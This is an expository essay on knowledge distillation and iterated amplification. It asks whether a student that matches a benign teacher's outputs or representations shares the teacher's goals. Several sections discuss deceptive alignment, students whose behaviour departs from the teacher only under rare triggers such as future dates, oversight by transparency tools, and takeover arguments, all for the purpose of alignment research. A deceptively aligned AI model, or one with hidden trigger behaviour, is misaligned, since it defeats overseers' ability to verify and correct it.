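# Whether internal similarity to a benign teacher shows that a distilled student shares its goals

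## Distillation and the safety argument that rests on it

Distillation means training one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to save money, since the student is usually smaller or faster than the teacher and keeps much of its skill.

Distillation also has a use in AI safety. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed iterated amplification, in which a person works with many copies of a model to form a stronger overseer, and a new model then learns to reproduce that overseer's work. The cycle repeats with increasingly capable models. The hope is that if the first overseer is benign, meaning that it is not trying to bring about outcomes its principals (the people it acts for) would reject, then every later model will be benign too. One defence of that hope is that if a student's internal reasoning matches its teacher's,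 the student will presumably have the same goals. But ordinary distillation compares the two systems only by their outputs, so it is far from obvious that the student shares its teacher's reasoning or goals.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model, given some text, assigns a score called a logit to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, whose 2015 paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* gave the method its standard form, used a softmax with an adjustable temperature T:

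pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures flatten the distribution. Suppose the teacher's logits for three candidate tokens are 5, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At T = 4 they are 57%, 27% and 16%. The second and third tokens now have enough weight for the student to learn that the teacher scores the second well above the third. Training on the correct token alone would not provide that information.

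The student computes its own softened probabilities q at the same temperature, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This is zero when the distributions agree, and it grows large when the student gives little probability to something the teacher favours. Where the correct answer y is also available, the full loss adds a term for it:

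L = α T² KL(p‖q) + (1 − α) CE(y, q at T = 1)

CE is cross-entropy, here just minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct answer, and α sets the balance between copying the teacher and being right. The factor T² is there because the gradients from the softened term shrink roughly as 1/T². (Hinton and his co-authors wrote the first term as a cross-entropy too. It differs from the KL divergence only by the teacher's own entropy, which the student cannot change.)

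Google DeepMind trained its Gemma 3 models, released in March 2025, with a simplified version of this method. For each token of training text, the developers sampled 256 entries from the teacher's distribution in proportion to their probabilities, set all other probabilities to zero, and rescaled the remaining ones to sum to one. They then trained the student on the resulting distribution with a cross-entropy loss. Developers who have only the teacher's text, without its probabilities, train the student to predict that text token by token.

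In each case the loss depends only on outputs. The standard formula has no term for the student's internal activations and covers only inputs in the training set.

### One round of iterated amplification

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, starts from a trade-off. A model trained by broad reinforcement learning, which rewards it for the outcomes of its actions in the world, may discover strategies that no human would have found. But nobody knows how to specify a reward that captures everything people care about, and fully optimising an almost-right reward could be disastrous. A model that imitates a human expert stays much closer to known human behaviour, which reduces the risk without removing it but also limits the model's ability. Iterated amplification tries to raise this limit by giving the model something better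 than a human to imitate.

The inspiration is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its neural network suggests moves, and a slow tree search amplifies the network by exploring the consequences of those moves to find better ones. The network then distils the search by learning to predict the moves it found, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

Cotra's example is a personal assistant. A human, H, first trains a model, A[0], to do the job as H would, including reading instructions, writing emails and putting together a schedule. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it runs much faster and in as many copies as H likes. H then does the job again using those copies as assistants. One copy finds the best time for the client's recurring meetings, another works out lunch, another balances the client's budget, and H combines the results. Cotra writes this larger system as Amplify(H,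 A[0]). It is slow and resource-intensive, but it makes better decisions than A[0] does alone. In the last step, called distillation, a new model, A[1], learns to produce the larger system's results quickly. H then repeats the process with copies of the more capable A[1] in place of A[0].

In pseudocode, the scheme starts with a random model A and repeats A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)). On the first pass the assistants are useless, so H can ignore them, and the step reduces to Distill(H).

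Both procedures were plans that, as Cotra notes, relied on capabilities that did not yet exist. OpenAI had run experiments only on toy algorithmic problems when it published *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018).

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the limit of the purely imitative version. Each model imitates a human who can consult the model, so the process has a fixed point, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that human would with access to the same machine. This amounts to an enormous tree of people consulting people. Training reaches HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time, so HCH is an ideal to reason about. It is attractive because humans do all the thinking, and one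 can choose the humans and tell them how to work. A real student only approximates the tree's answers, so there is no such assurance about how it thinks.

### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger separates two ways in which such a plan can fail. Outer alignment is about whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimise the objective. In imitative amplification, the objective is closeness to the amplified human, and in the limit to HCH, so outer alignment depends on whether HCH is benign. Inner alignment is about whether the trained model is actually trying to optimise that objective.

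The second can fail even when the first holds, because two students can have the same tiny loss on every training example but different aims. One might produce the overseer's answers and have no further aim, while the other has an aim of its own and gives those answers because it has worked out that good imitators get deployed. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. A third student might, without any deception, pursue a proxy that happened to go along with good answers during training but may lead to different answers later. The KL term is the same for all three. A perfect teacher doesn't help, since the problem is the aim the student acquired while learning to match it.

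### The argument, premise by premise

The appeal to internal likeness is an attempt to close that gap. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The overseer is benign.
2. The amplified overseer, a person working with many copies of the current model, stays benign.
3. The student reproduces the overseer's reasoning, and not only its answers.
4. Whatever reasons in the same way has the same goals.
5. So the student is benign, and can serve in the next round.

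If the premises hold in every round, the conclusion holds for the whole chain by induction. But the premises do not all come from the same source, and two of them are missing from the original case.

The argument starts by assuming that the overseer is benign, and people on both sides mostly grant this. Cotra begins with an aligned human. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique that includes Christiano's replies, is willing to call a few people reasonably aligned, including Christiano. Cotra lists the overseer staying benign after amplification as one of the necessary properties. She hopes it will because each copy still acts as a human assistant would in each of its decisions. Yudkowsky objects that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning itself. Christiano agrees, and his case depends on building the system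 so that no harmful optimisation starts in it.

The induction can also fail because an agent may be benign only with high probability, and the chance of failure can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, as Christiano saw early on. Suppose each of the overseer's decisions draws on a thousand consultations, and a single bad answer can spoil the decision. A failure rate of one in a billion then becomes about one in a million after one round and one in a thousand after two. His remedy was to require that amplification increase reliability as well as ability.

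In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong objects to Cotra's requirement that both procedures "preserve alignment". He thinks the phrase has no valid meaning, because alignment is nearly always conditional on what a system is doing and how much power it has. A spam filter is aligned as long as it cannot influence the sending or receiving of messages, and a question-answering system as long as it stays contained. Armstrong has no real objection to distillation as such and regards its success as an empirical matter. Let T[n] be the tasks that model A[n] attempts and P[n] the policies it can choose among. In a modest sense, preserving alignment would mean that the successor, A[n+1], can be trusted wherever A[n] could, so long as it is held to T[n] and P[n]. Armstrong accepts that some process could probably achieve that. But the scheme needs A[n+1] to be aligned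 on a larger set of tasks, T[n+1], with a wider set of policies, P[n+1], and A[n]'s good conduct on the old tasks does not establish this.

This seems to be a bigger problem for amplification than for distillation. The student learns directly from the amplified overseer, which already handles the new tasks, though slowly, so its examples are at least of the right kind. But those examples may not cover the student's new power. A model that runs a thousand times faster than its teacher, in many copies, has options that the teacher never had the chance to refuse. Armstrong's point also limits the premise that the overseer is benign. The overseer is benign only for certain tasks and certain powers, and the same limit applies to even a flawless copy. One commenter replied to Armstrong that Christiano aims to pass on corrigibility rather than a set of values. Corrigibility is roughly a disposition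 to help the user and leave the user in control, and it might survive copying errors better than values do. The same commenter allowed that this advantage may be illusory.

### What the original case relied on

Nobody in these exchanges claims that the student reproduces the overseer's reasoning. Cotra requires a faster agent that behaves as the human would have behaved, without picking up misaligned optimisation or losing important parts of what the human values. This leaves open how the agent arrives at its answers. Her own model for the scheme, AlphaGo Zero, suggests that the student would not reproduce the overseer's reasoning. Its network learns to guess the result of the search without carrying the search out, and that shortcut is the whole benefit of distilling it. Hubinger likewise expects a competitive student to compress what its targets do. The student may still share something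 important with its teacher's reasoning, but anyone who claims this would have to specify what is shared and show that it is.

Some versions of the scheme train the student on the overseer's scores instead of examples to imitate. Cotra allows the overseer to use narrow reinforcement learning, scoring each choice for how reasonable it looks. Christiano has described maximising the overseer's approval as his preferred form of distillation.

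The claim that similar reasoning brings similar goals has a closer precedent in an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky granted, for the sake of argument, that an exact imitation of a human would have exactly the human's alignment properties, and said this was the idea that interested him in Christiano's work. He then asked how quickly that guarantee weakens when the imitation is imperfect, which became a separate dispute. More important for the history of the argument, Christiano replied that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, but that he did not find it plausible and did not intend his approach to work that way.

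Christiano named two other supports. One is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer judges the weaker agent's actions with some view into its cognition, for example because the agent shares weights with a second model that generates explanations. The other is a set of techniques for worst-case performance. These would involve searching for situations in which the agent is especially likely to behave badly, proving that it won't, or understanding its internals well enough to see why it won't. Christiano wrote that if someone convinced him either support was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

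His own statements of the induction are also conditional. In 2017 he claimed that the trained agent is benign if the overseer is benign and if reward learning and robustness both have working solutions. Robustness here means that the agent stays benign on inputs unlike those in training. He later made the hope for distillation conditional on the expert being "smart enough" relative to the agent in training.

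So the original safety argument relies on imitation or approval, plus oversight during training. The overseer searches the student's internals for signs of trouble, not for resemblance to the teacher, so it could pass a student that works nothing like its teacher or reject one that works very much like it.

Hubinger made the same distinction. Asked on the LessWrong forum in 2020 whether iterated amplification addresses inner alignment, he agreed that it is primarily a proposal for outer alignment, and added that Christiano had discussed how one might solve inner alignment in such a setting. His overview from the same year describes two versions of imitative amplification, each with a separate safeguard. In one, the amplified overseer inspects the model whenever the training target changes, using transparency tools and adversarial inputs to look for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. In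 the other, called relaxed adversarial training, the model trains on both the imitation loss and the overseer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. He acknowledges that although the overseer is always at least as strong as the systems the model learned to imitate, the model may become stronger than those systems through compression, and a model that is already deceptive may be able to hide its deception.

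The two premises about reasoning therefore strengthen the case that Christiano and Cotra made. They are appealing because oversight has to succeed again in every round, possibly against a student that is concealing something. If similar reasoning guaranteed similar goals, a developer could measure the similarity and continue if it was high enough.

But researchers cannot measure "the same reasoning" directly. They can measure several more specific things, and the argument depends on inferring each from the one before. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs. The first inference is that the student therefore also forms the teacher's representations, the patterns of internal activations that a network produces for its inputs. The second is that matching representations imply matching circuits, the sets of components that together produce a given behaviour, although two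 networks could hold the same information and use it differently. The third is that matching circuits imply matching goals, where a goal is whatever in a system selects actions for their expected outcomes across many situations.

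## What matching the teacher's outputs shows

The first inference starts from a student whose outputs match its teacher's. In practice, they often match less closely than people assume, partly because people tend to check whether the student's answers are correct, and a student can give correct answers without agreeing with its teacher.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, and accuracy is how often a model's outputs are correct. Suppose a teacher and a student each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly, so their accuracy is the same. They agree on all 100 questions if they make the same ten mistakes, but on only 80 if they miss entirely different questions.

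In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measured the two separately. Their main measure of fidelity is top-1 agreement, the share of test inputs for which teacher and student rank the same answer first. They also report the average KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that teacher and student assign to every answer.

Two unrelated models agree whenever both are right, so agreement figures need careful reading. A model with 75% accuracy and one with 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs. To control for this, Stanton and colleagues used the same procedure to distill a second student from a different teacher, then measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. In many cases it agreed nearly as often as the first teacher's own student did, so much of what looks like copying comes from both models being right.

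### Why capable students failed to match

Their easiest test used LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. They trained a teacher on only 200 images so that it would make many mistakes (it was about 85% accurate), then distilled it into a network with the same architecture using far more images. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images, so it must have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

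Larger networks matched their teachers much less closely. In the next test, the teacher and student were both ResNet-56 networks, which sorted small photographs into 100 categories. The student had the capacity to match its teacher perfectly, since it would have done so with the teacher's weights, but even with the largest training set it agreed with the teacher on fewer than 80% of test images. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, agreement reached 86% with the best of several ways of varying the training images.

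A different architecture, a larger image dataset and a text-classification task all gave similar results. The main cause of the mismatch was that training failed to find weights that match the teacher, even on the examples it used. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its *training* images after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The other main explanation was that the training examples don't determine what the teacher does elsewhere, which Stanton and colleagues call an identifiability problem. More data and more varied data helped only a little.

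The most revealing experiment changed where the student started. Its initial weights θₛ were a mixture of the teacher's final weights θₜ and random weights θᵣ:

θₛ = λθₜ + (1 − λ)θᵣ

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student settled on a poor solution and still disagreed with its teacher. At λ = 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. So a matching solution exists, and training can reach it from nearby, but training did not reach it from an ordinary student's random start. Starting the student from the teacher's weights from before its own training did not increase agreement (77.1%, against 77.2% from a random start), although the two networks' internal activations were very slightly more alike.

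Some of these students were more accurate on photographs than their teachers, which was possible only because they had failed to copy them exactly. The safety argument relies on the student matching a teacher we have reason to trust, so these differences are a problem for it even though they improved accuracy.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages elsewhere. But later work on images also found a gap. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) includes a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a ResNet-50 teacher and a smaller ResNet-18 student. The two models disagreed on 26.4% of images without distillation and 23.5% with it. Distillation brought their full probability distributions much closer together (one measure of the distance fell from 0.260 to 0.106), but only slightly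 increased how often their top answers agreed.

Students do still learn from their teachers. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, gave students a tenth of the data that their teacher had seen. On the same 100-category task, students trained on the correct labels reached 35% accuracy, and students trained on the teacher's probabilities reached 61%. Softening the labels without a teacher added less than half a percentage point to the accuracy from correct labels. The teacher's outputs carry a lot of usable information, but a student can use it well without becoming a close copy.

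### Fidelity in language models

A language model produces a new set of probabilities at every token, so there are more ways to measure a student's fidelity to its teacher and to misread the result. Several recent measurements come from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the tokens that the teacher and student each ranked highest, and found that the tokens on both lists carried 97–99% of each model's total probability. This overlap can be high even when the models rank the shared tokens differently. If the teacher gives two tokens 90% and 8%, and the student gives them 8% and 90%, the shared tokens carry 98% of the probability for both models. The figure also stayed in that range throughout training, so it shows little about what distillation added.

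*ResOPD* (2026) instead measured the probability the teacher assigned to the student's text. In a run on mathematics problems, the teacher's average negative log-likelihood fell from about 0.46 to 0.36 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural). This means the teacher's typical probability for the student's next token rose from about 63% to 70%. That is progress, but a student can also score well on this measure by becoming repetitive, since repetitive text is easy to predict. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) raises this problem and also measures how well the student predicts text the teacher wrote, which repetition doesn't improve.

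A student's written reasoning can also differ from its teacher's when their final answers agree. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled models from the Qwen and LLaMA families on a range of reasoning tasks. They report that small Qwen students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on 89.1% of final answers in one set of arithmetic word problems and 94.5% in another. They also compared the models' written reasoning using BLEU, a score for shared sequences of words. Distillation brought the student's reasoning closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did. But this closeness was almost unrelated to the student's performance, with a rank correlation of 0.01 on two of the maths benchmarks. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that distillation can pass on the ability to do a task without passing on the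 teacher's way of doing it.

I̶t is fair to object that BLEU penalises a paraphrase.

A second measure, which compares the meaning of sentences, ranked the students in nearly the same order, so that is probably not the whole explanation. But both measures compare written text, and neither shows how the network produced it.

### Departures that tests miss

Even very high average agreement leaves room for rare exceptions. Suppose a student departs from its teacher on one input in a million, and a developer tests it on 100,000 inputs drawn from the same mix as real use. The chance of meeting at least one departure is

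1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

Suppose a student departs from its teacher's outputs on one input in a million. A test on 100,000 random inputs would find no departures about nine times in ten, yet a billion uses of the model would produce about 1,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, a developer would need to test about three million inputs and find no departures.

Training also puts little pressure on such cases. A KL divergence of 10 nats on the exceptional input, which is a drastic disagreement, raises the average loss by 0.00001 nats. The improvement in the *ResOPD* run was 10,000 times larger.

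The problem is worse if the student departs from the teacher only under a condition that never occurs in training. Suppose a student behaves differently only when a prompt mentions a date after its training data ends. The loss is averaged over training inputs, none of which contains such a date, so it is the same with or without this behaviour. More training on the same data won't help. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) points out that the student never receives information about the teacher's behaviour away from the training text. Its remedy, feeding perturbed inputs to the models early in training, improved distillation but only widens the set of inputs on which the student learns from the teacher.

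Students usually behave sensibly on new inputs because the same weights handle old and new ones, but the loss doesn't guarantee that they will do what the teacher would. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), some students matched their teachers' conditional behaviour on the usual score but showed it under a narrower range of conditions. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) likewise found that broad properties of a teacher passed to students more readily than behaviour tied to a rare condition.

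### How much error an imitation can contain

The safety question is whether errors like these matter. In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky explained that exact imitation interested him because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid what he calls the X-and-only-X problem. For example, if we ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, we can easily check that the program works. It is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals.

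He argued that the safety of an inexact imitation depends on how it is inexact. If we somehow knew that the student was exactly like Paul Christiano but five IQ points less clever, we could be fairly confident that it would not hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver. Knowing only that no human could tell its outputs from a person's would not protect us against harmful features that humans can't detect. Numerical closeness between outputs didn't reassure him much either, since a clever adversary can do a lot of damage with a small change.

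A low per-token KL divergence in distillation doesn't establish that the student's full answers are like the teacher's. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two models give to any event differ by at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats per token, the probabilities they give to any next token differ by at most ten percentage points. But over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the divergence adds up to 20 nats, so the bound exceeds 100% and places no limit on the difference. The full answers may still be very similar.

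Yudkowsky also thought imitating a person exactly would take more ability than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to play Go so much like a particular master that scholars can't tell the difference than to beat him. Christiano agreed, and hoped instead to train imperfect imitations that make many mistakes but do no harmful optimisation, so the student could be much less capable than the teacher without becoming misaligned as a result. His position depends on the student's errors being harmless in this way, and he looked to oversight and worst-case techniques to make them so.

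Christiano gave a further reason for tolerance in his 2017 post *Corrigibility*. He argues that corrigibility is a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an agent that starts out roughly corrigible will tend to become more so. An agent with a slightly wrong copy of our values will normally want to keep that copy, and will pass the error on to any successor it builds. A corrigible agent has a reason to fix the error, because even a rough model of what its overseer wants includes the overseer's wish for that model to improve. For example, an agent doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press its off button.

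If that is right, a student only needs to be close enough to its teacher to fall within the basin. But the post also describes an agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values and sees correction as a way to serve them. This agent would not recover from a slight difference in values, which would make it the overseer's adversary. Both agents turn off when asked during training, so matching the teacher on those examples can't show which one the developer has.

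Christiano also acknowledges that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility can itself fail on unusual inputs, so it can't serve as the protection against those failures. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Max Harms, who built a related proposal on the idea that almost-corrigible systems would help people make them fully corrigible. Harms has since pointed out that a small gap in corrigibility need not correspond to a small change in the system. A nearly corrigible network might need a completely different architecture to become fully corrigible.

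### Whether a dangerous imitator would be a bad one

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that much of this worry is misplaced. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well, so it will probably not do this.

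A takeover would not necessarily be easy to predict from tests, even though it would be easy to recognise as unhuman. Suppose a judge sees one response to a random input and has to say whether it came from the teacher or from a student that departs from the teacher on one input in a million. Even a perfect judge's chance of being right would exceed that of a coin toss by at most one in two million. Real students are much easier to spot. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that distillation made it harder, but not impossible, for judges to identify the teacher, with style and formatting among the main giveaways. These differences appear all the time, and a judge who catches them learns little about a rare one.

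Cohen and Hutter's case depends on good imitation extending to situations where a catastrophe is possible, not on a tester catching the imitator. They argue that imitation should extend this far because learning algorithms tend to favour simpler explanations of the training data. A model that always acts like a human is a simpler explanation than one that acts like a human in most contexts but pursues some goal by the most effective means in a few special ones.

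This seems like a decent argument against arbitrary exceptions. The low fidelity that Stanton and colleagues found is weak evidence against it, since misclassifying ordinary photographs is very different from pursuing a hidden aim. But the argument only applies to a student that imitates humans. In iterated amplification, the later teachers are people working with many copies of a model, and there is no long record of how such systems behave when they could take power. The argument also doesn't cover students trained on the overseer's approval, because Cohen and Hutter treat systems that choose actions to maximise reward as a different and more worrying case.

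Hubinger objects that we can't tell from good imitation why a model imitates. In an online discussion about copying a trusted person called Bob, he wrote that a model which merely looks as if it behaves like Bob is clearly not safe to amplify. In his view, training has probably produced a model with some other objective, whose behaviour happens to correlate well with Bob's, rather than one that cares about imitating Bob. His objection requires only that such models exist and that training can find them.

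Hubinger points out a complication for the argument from similarity: even a model that sincerely tries to imitate Bob doesn't have Bob's goals. Bob wants to help people, while the model wants to resemble Bob and might try to acquire more computing power to simulate him better. Hubinger thinks some natural kinds of imitator would not do this, because their objective concerns only their own outputs and not the state of the world. A developer would still have to find out whether training had produced one of these.

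Cohen and Hutter reply directly to the 2019 account of deceptive alignment by Hubinger and colleagues. They call the goal-directed part of the network that does the deceiving a subagent. Their first objection is that the subagent would have to believe it is part of a program running on Earth, whose outputs affect its later weights during training and the world after deployment. Nothing in imitation training requires this belief. To help predict what a human would do, the subagent needs only a model of a short computation that ends when the prediction is made. A student trained on large amounts of text will know a lot about computers, AI training and deployment, but Cohen and Hutter distinguish this knowledge from treating one's own outputs as actions in the world.

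Their second objection is about how training changes the weights. A deceptive network must contain some part that works out what a human would do. The subagent's only useful job during training is the trivial one of passing that part's answer along. Gradient descent should therefore replace the subagent with something simpler, or put its weights to better use. The subagent could not easily prevent this, because its only real choice is whether to approve the answer, which gives it little control over how thousands or millions of weights change.

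Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not conclusive. It is most convincing when the subagent is separate from the part that imitates. If the planning that serves the hidden goal also helps with imitation, gradient descent may preserve it for that reason. The original account claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen, and Cohen and Hutter note that its examples came from reinforcement learning.

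So the disagreement is about whether the student has a planner separate from the part that imitates, whether that planner treats its outputs as actions in the world, and whether training gradually removes it. Better output tests would catch more of the rare departures, but they can't establish why a student behaves well when it does. That is the reason to look at its activations, although matching outputs do not guarantee matching activations, except in some theorems with strict conditions.

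## What matching representations shows

Under a mild condition, two networks with exactly the same outputs must have closely related representations (patterns of internal activations) in their final layers. But no real student matches its teacher exactly, and when the outputs are only close, the representations can be completely different.

### What follows from identical outputs

The last layer of a language model turns a text x into a list of m numbers, the embedding f(x). The model also has a list of m numbers for each token y, the unembedding g(y). The logit for y is the dot product of the two lists, so the softmax formula becomes:

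p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over every token y′.

Different embeddings can give the same probabilities. If we double every embedding and halve every unembedding, all the logits stay the same. More generally, we can apply any invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch, to the embeddings and cancel it with an opposite change to the unembeddings.

The linear identifiability theorem shows that there is no other freedom. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, present it as the starting point for their own results. Let f be the teacher's embedding and f′ the student's. If the two models give every token the same probability on every input, and the teacher satisfies a diversity condition, then

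f(x) = A f′(x)

for some invertible matrix A, which is the same for all inputs. Diversity means that the teacher's embeddings span all m dimensions, and that the differences between its unembeddings do too. This requires more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it easily meets that requirement.

The proof compares each token y with a fixed reference token y₀. For the teacher, the logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y₀|x) equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), because the softmax's denominator cancels. The student has the same probabilities, so its own version of this expression has the same value. Each token therefore gives one linear equation connecting f(x) to f′(x), and diversity guarantees m independent equations, enough to solve for f(x). If the columns of L are the teacher's m unembedding differences and the columns of L′ are the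 corresponding student differences, then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = Af′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. The theorem implies that if a probe can predict any given property from the teacher's final layer, another probe can predict it equally well from the student's, even if the two networks have different architectures.

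The relation between teacher and student embeddings requires both to have the same number of dimensions, and students are often narrower than their teachers. A narrower student can't exactly match the outputs of a teacher that satisfies the diversity condition, because the student's logits can't vary in as many independent ways. The relation also holds only on inputs where the outputs agree, so it doesn't cover a rare input on which the student departs from its teacher. Real students don't match their teachers exactly even on ordinary inputs, as Stanton and colleagues found with photographs.

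### When the outputs are only close

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have nearly equal outputs, as measured by KL divergence, without having nearly equal representations. However small a divergence we ask for, there are two models that achieve it even though no linear map takes one model's embeddings close to the other's.

The construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In the first model, the classes have unembeddings of equal length that point in different directions, like the spokes of a wheel, and each input's embedding points closest to the spoke of its own class. In the second model, the spokes are rearranged so that the classes have different neighbours, and each input's embedding moves with its class. Both models rank the same class first on every input, but they rank different classes second, because the second-ranked class is always a neighbour of the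 first.

If all the spokes are made longer, both models become more confident. The top class then gets nearly all the probability, so the models' disagreement about the other classes hardly affects the KL divergence. The embeddings don't change, so they remain as different as before.

Nielsen and colleagues measure the difference with the mean canonical correlation. Canonical correlation analysis finds the pair of directions, one in each network's embedding space, along which the embeddings correlate most strongly across inputs. It then repeats the search among directions uncorrelated with those already found. The average of these correlations is 1 if an invertible linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other, and close to 0 if the two have no linear relation. When they lengthened the unembeddings from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but the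 mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

Something similar can happen in ordinary training. In one experiment, image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One network placed the trucks between the cars and the ships, while another placed them between the cars and the horses. The two networks did about equally well on test images, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Training can therefore produce rearrangements of this kind. But the KL divergence between the networks' output distributions was about 1.1 nats, which is not small, so this example doesn't show that the rearrangements persist when the outputs are very close.

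The theorem shows only that such pairs exist. Training might rarely produce them, and there is some evidence that they are less common among larger networks. The same researchers trained networks from 16 to 256 units wide on a simple two-dimensional classification task, with twenty random starts at each width. The wider networks had more similar representations, and their similarity varied less from one start to another. The representations may therefore match when the KL divergence is low, but a low KL divergence can't establish that they do.

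### Matching the logits instead

KL divergence fails here because it gives so little weight to unlikely tokens. In a later paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace it with a distance that counts every token equally. Let u(x) be the teacher's list of logits for an input, shifted so that they average zero, and u′(x) the student's. The squared logit distance is the average over inputs of

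‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences over all tokens. Suppose the teacher gives some token a probability of one in a million and the student gives it one in a billion. This adds less than 0.00001 nats to the KL divergence, but about 48 to the squared logit distance.

With this distance, close outputs do force similar representations. If d² is the squared logit distance, then

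mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

where m is again the number of dimensions. The teacher's logits vary in m independent directions, and μ is their variance in the weakest one. If the teacher barely uses one of its dimensions, μ is tiny and so is the guarantee, since a small error in the logits could wipe that dimension out.

For example, suppose a model has 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions, μ is 5, and the student's logits are typically off by 0.1. Then d² is 50,000 × 0.01 = 500, and the mean canonical correlation must be at least 0.9. A related theorem shows that if a linear probe can read a concept from the teacher's embeddings, some linear probe can read it from the student's with an error that shrinks in proportion to d².

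But most distillation minimises KL divergence, so a developer who wants this guarantee has to get from one to the other. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL

provided that neither model ever gives any token a probability below τ, with τ less than a third. The probabilities of 50,000 tokens must sum to one, so τ can be at most 1/50,000. The factor in front of the KL divergence is then at least about 23 million. Even that is wildly optimistic, because τ can only be that high if the models always treat every token as equally likely.

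In the example above, ensuring a mean canonical correlation of 0.9 would require a KL divergence below about 0.00002 nats per token in this best case. If some tokens have a probability of one in a billion, the factor rises to about 1.7 trillion, and the KL divergence would have to be below 0.0000000003 nats. The KL guarantee is therefore useless in practice. A better proof wouldn't fix this, because the researchers also show that the dependence on 1/τ is tight apart from logarithmic factors.

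Common shortcuts in distillation give the student even less information about the teacher. Sampling only part of the teacher's distribution, as in Gemma 3's training, discards most of the information about unlikely tokens. A student that learns only from the teacher's text is never trained on the logits.

### What happened to the students' representations

Nielsen and colleagues trained students to minimise either the KL divergence from the teacher, the absolute differences between logits, or the squared differences. They used a synthetic task (7 classes, two-dimensional embeddings), the CIFAR-100 photographs (100 classes, 50 dimensions), and SUB, a set of generated bird images (33 classes, 10 dimensions). Each SUB image also has one of 33 labelled attributes, such as crest colour. The SUB teachers learned to identify both the class and the attribute, and the researchers tested whether a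 linear probe could read the attribute from each student. They averaged the results over five teachers with five students each.

| Data | Student trained to match | Class accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Probabilities (KL) | 0.999 | 0.580 | – |
| Synthetic | Logits (absolute) | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| Synthetic | Logits (squared) | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
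| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities (KL) | 0.480 | 0.515 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits (absolute) | 0.492 | 0.767 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits (squared) | 0.493 | 0.763 | – |
| SUB | Probabilities (KL) | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| SUB | Logits (absolute) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
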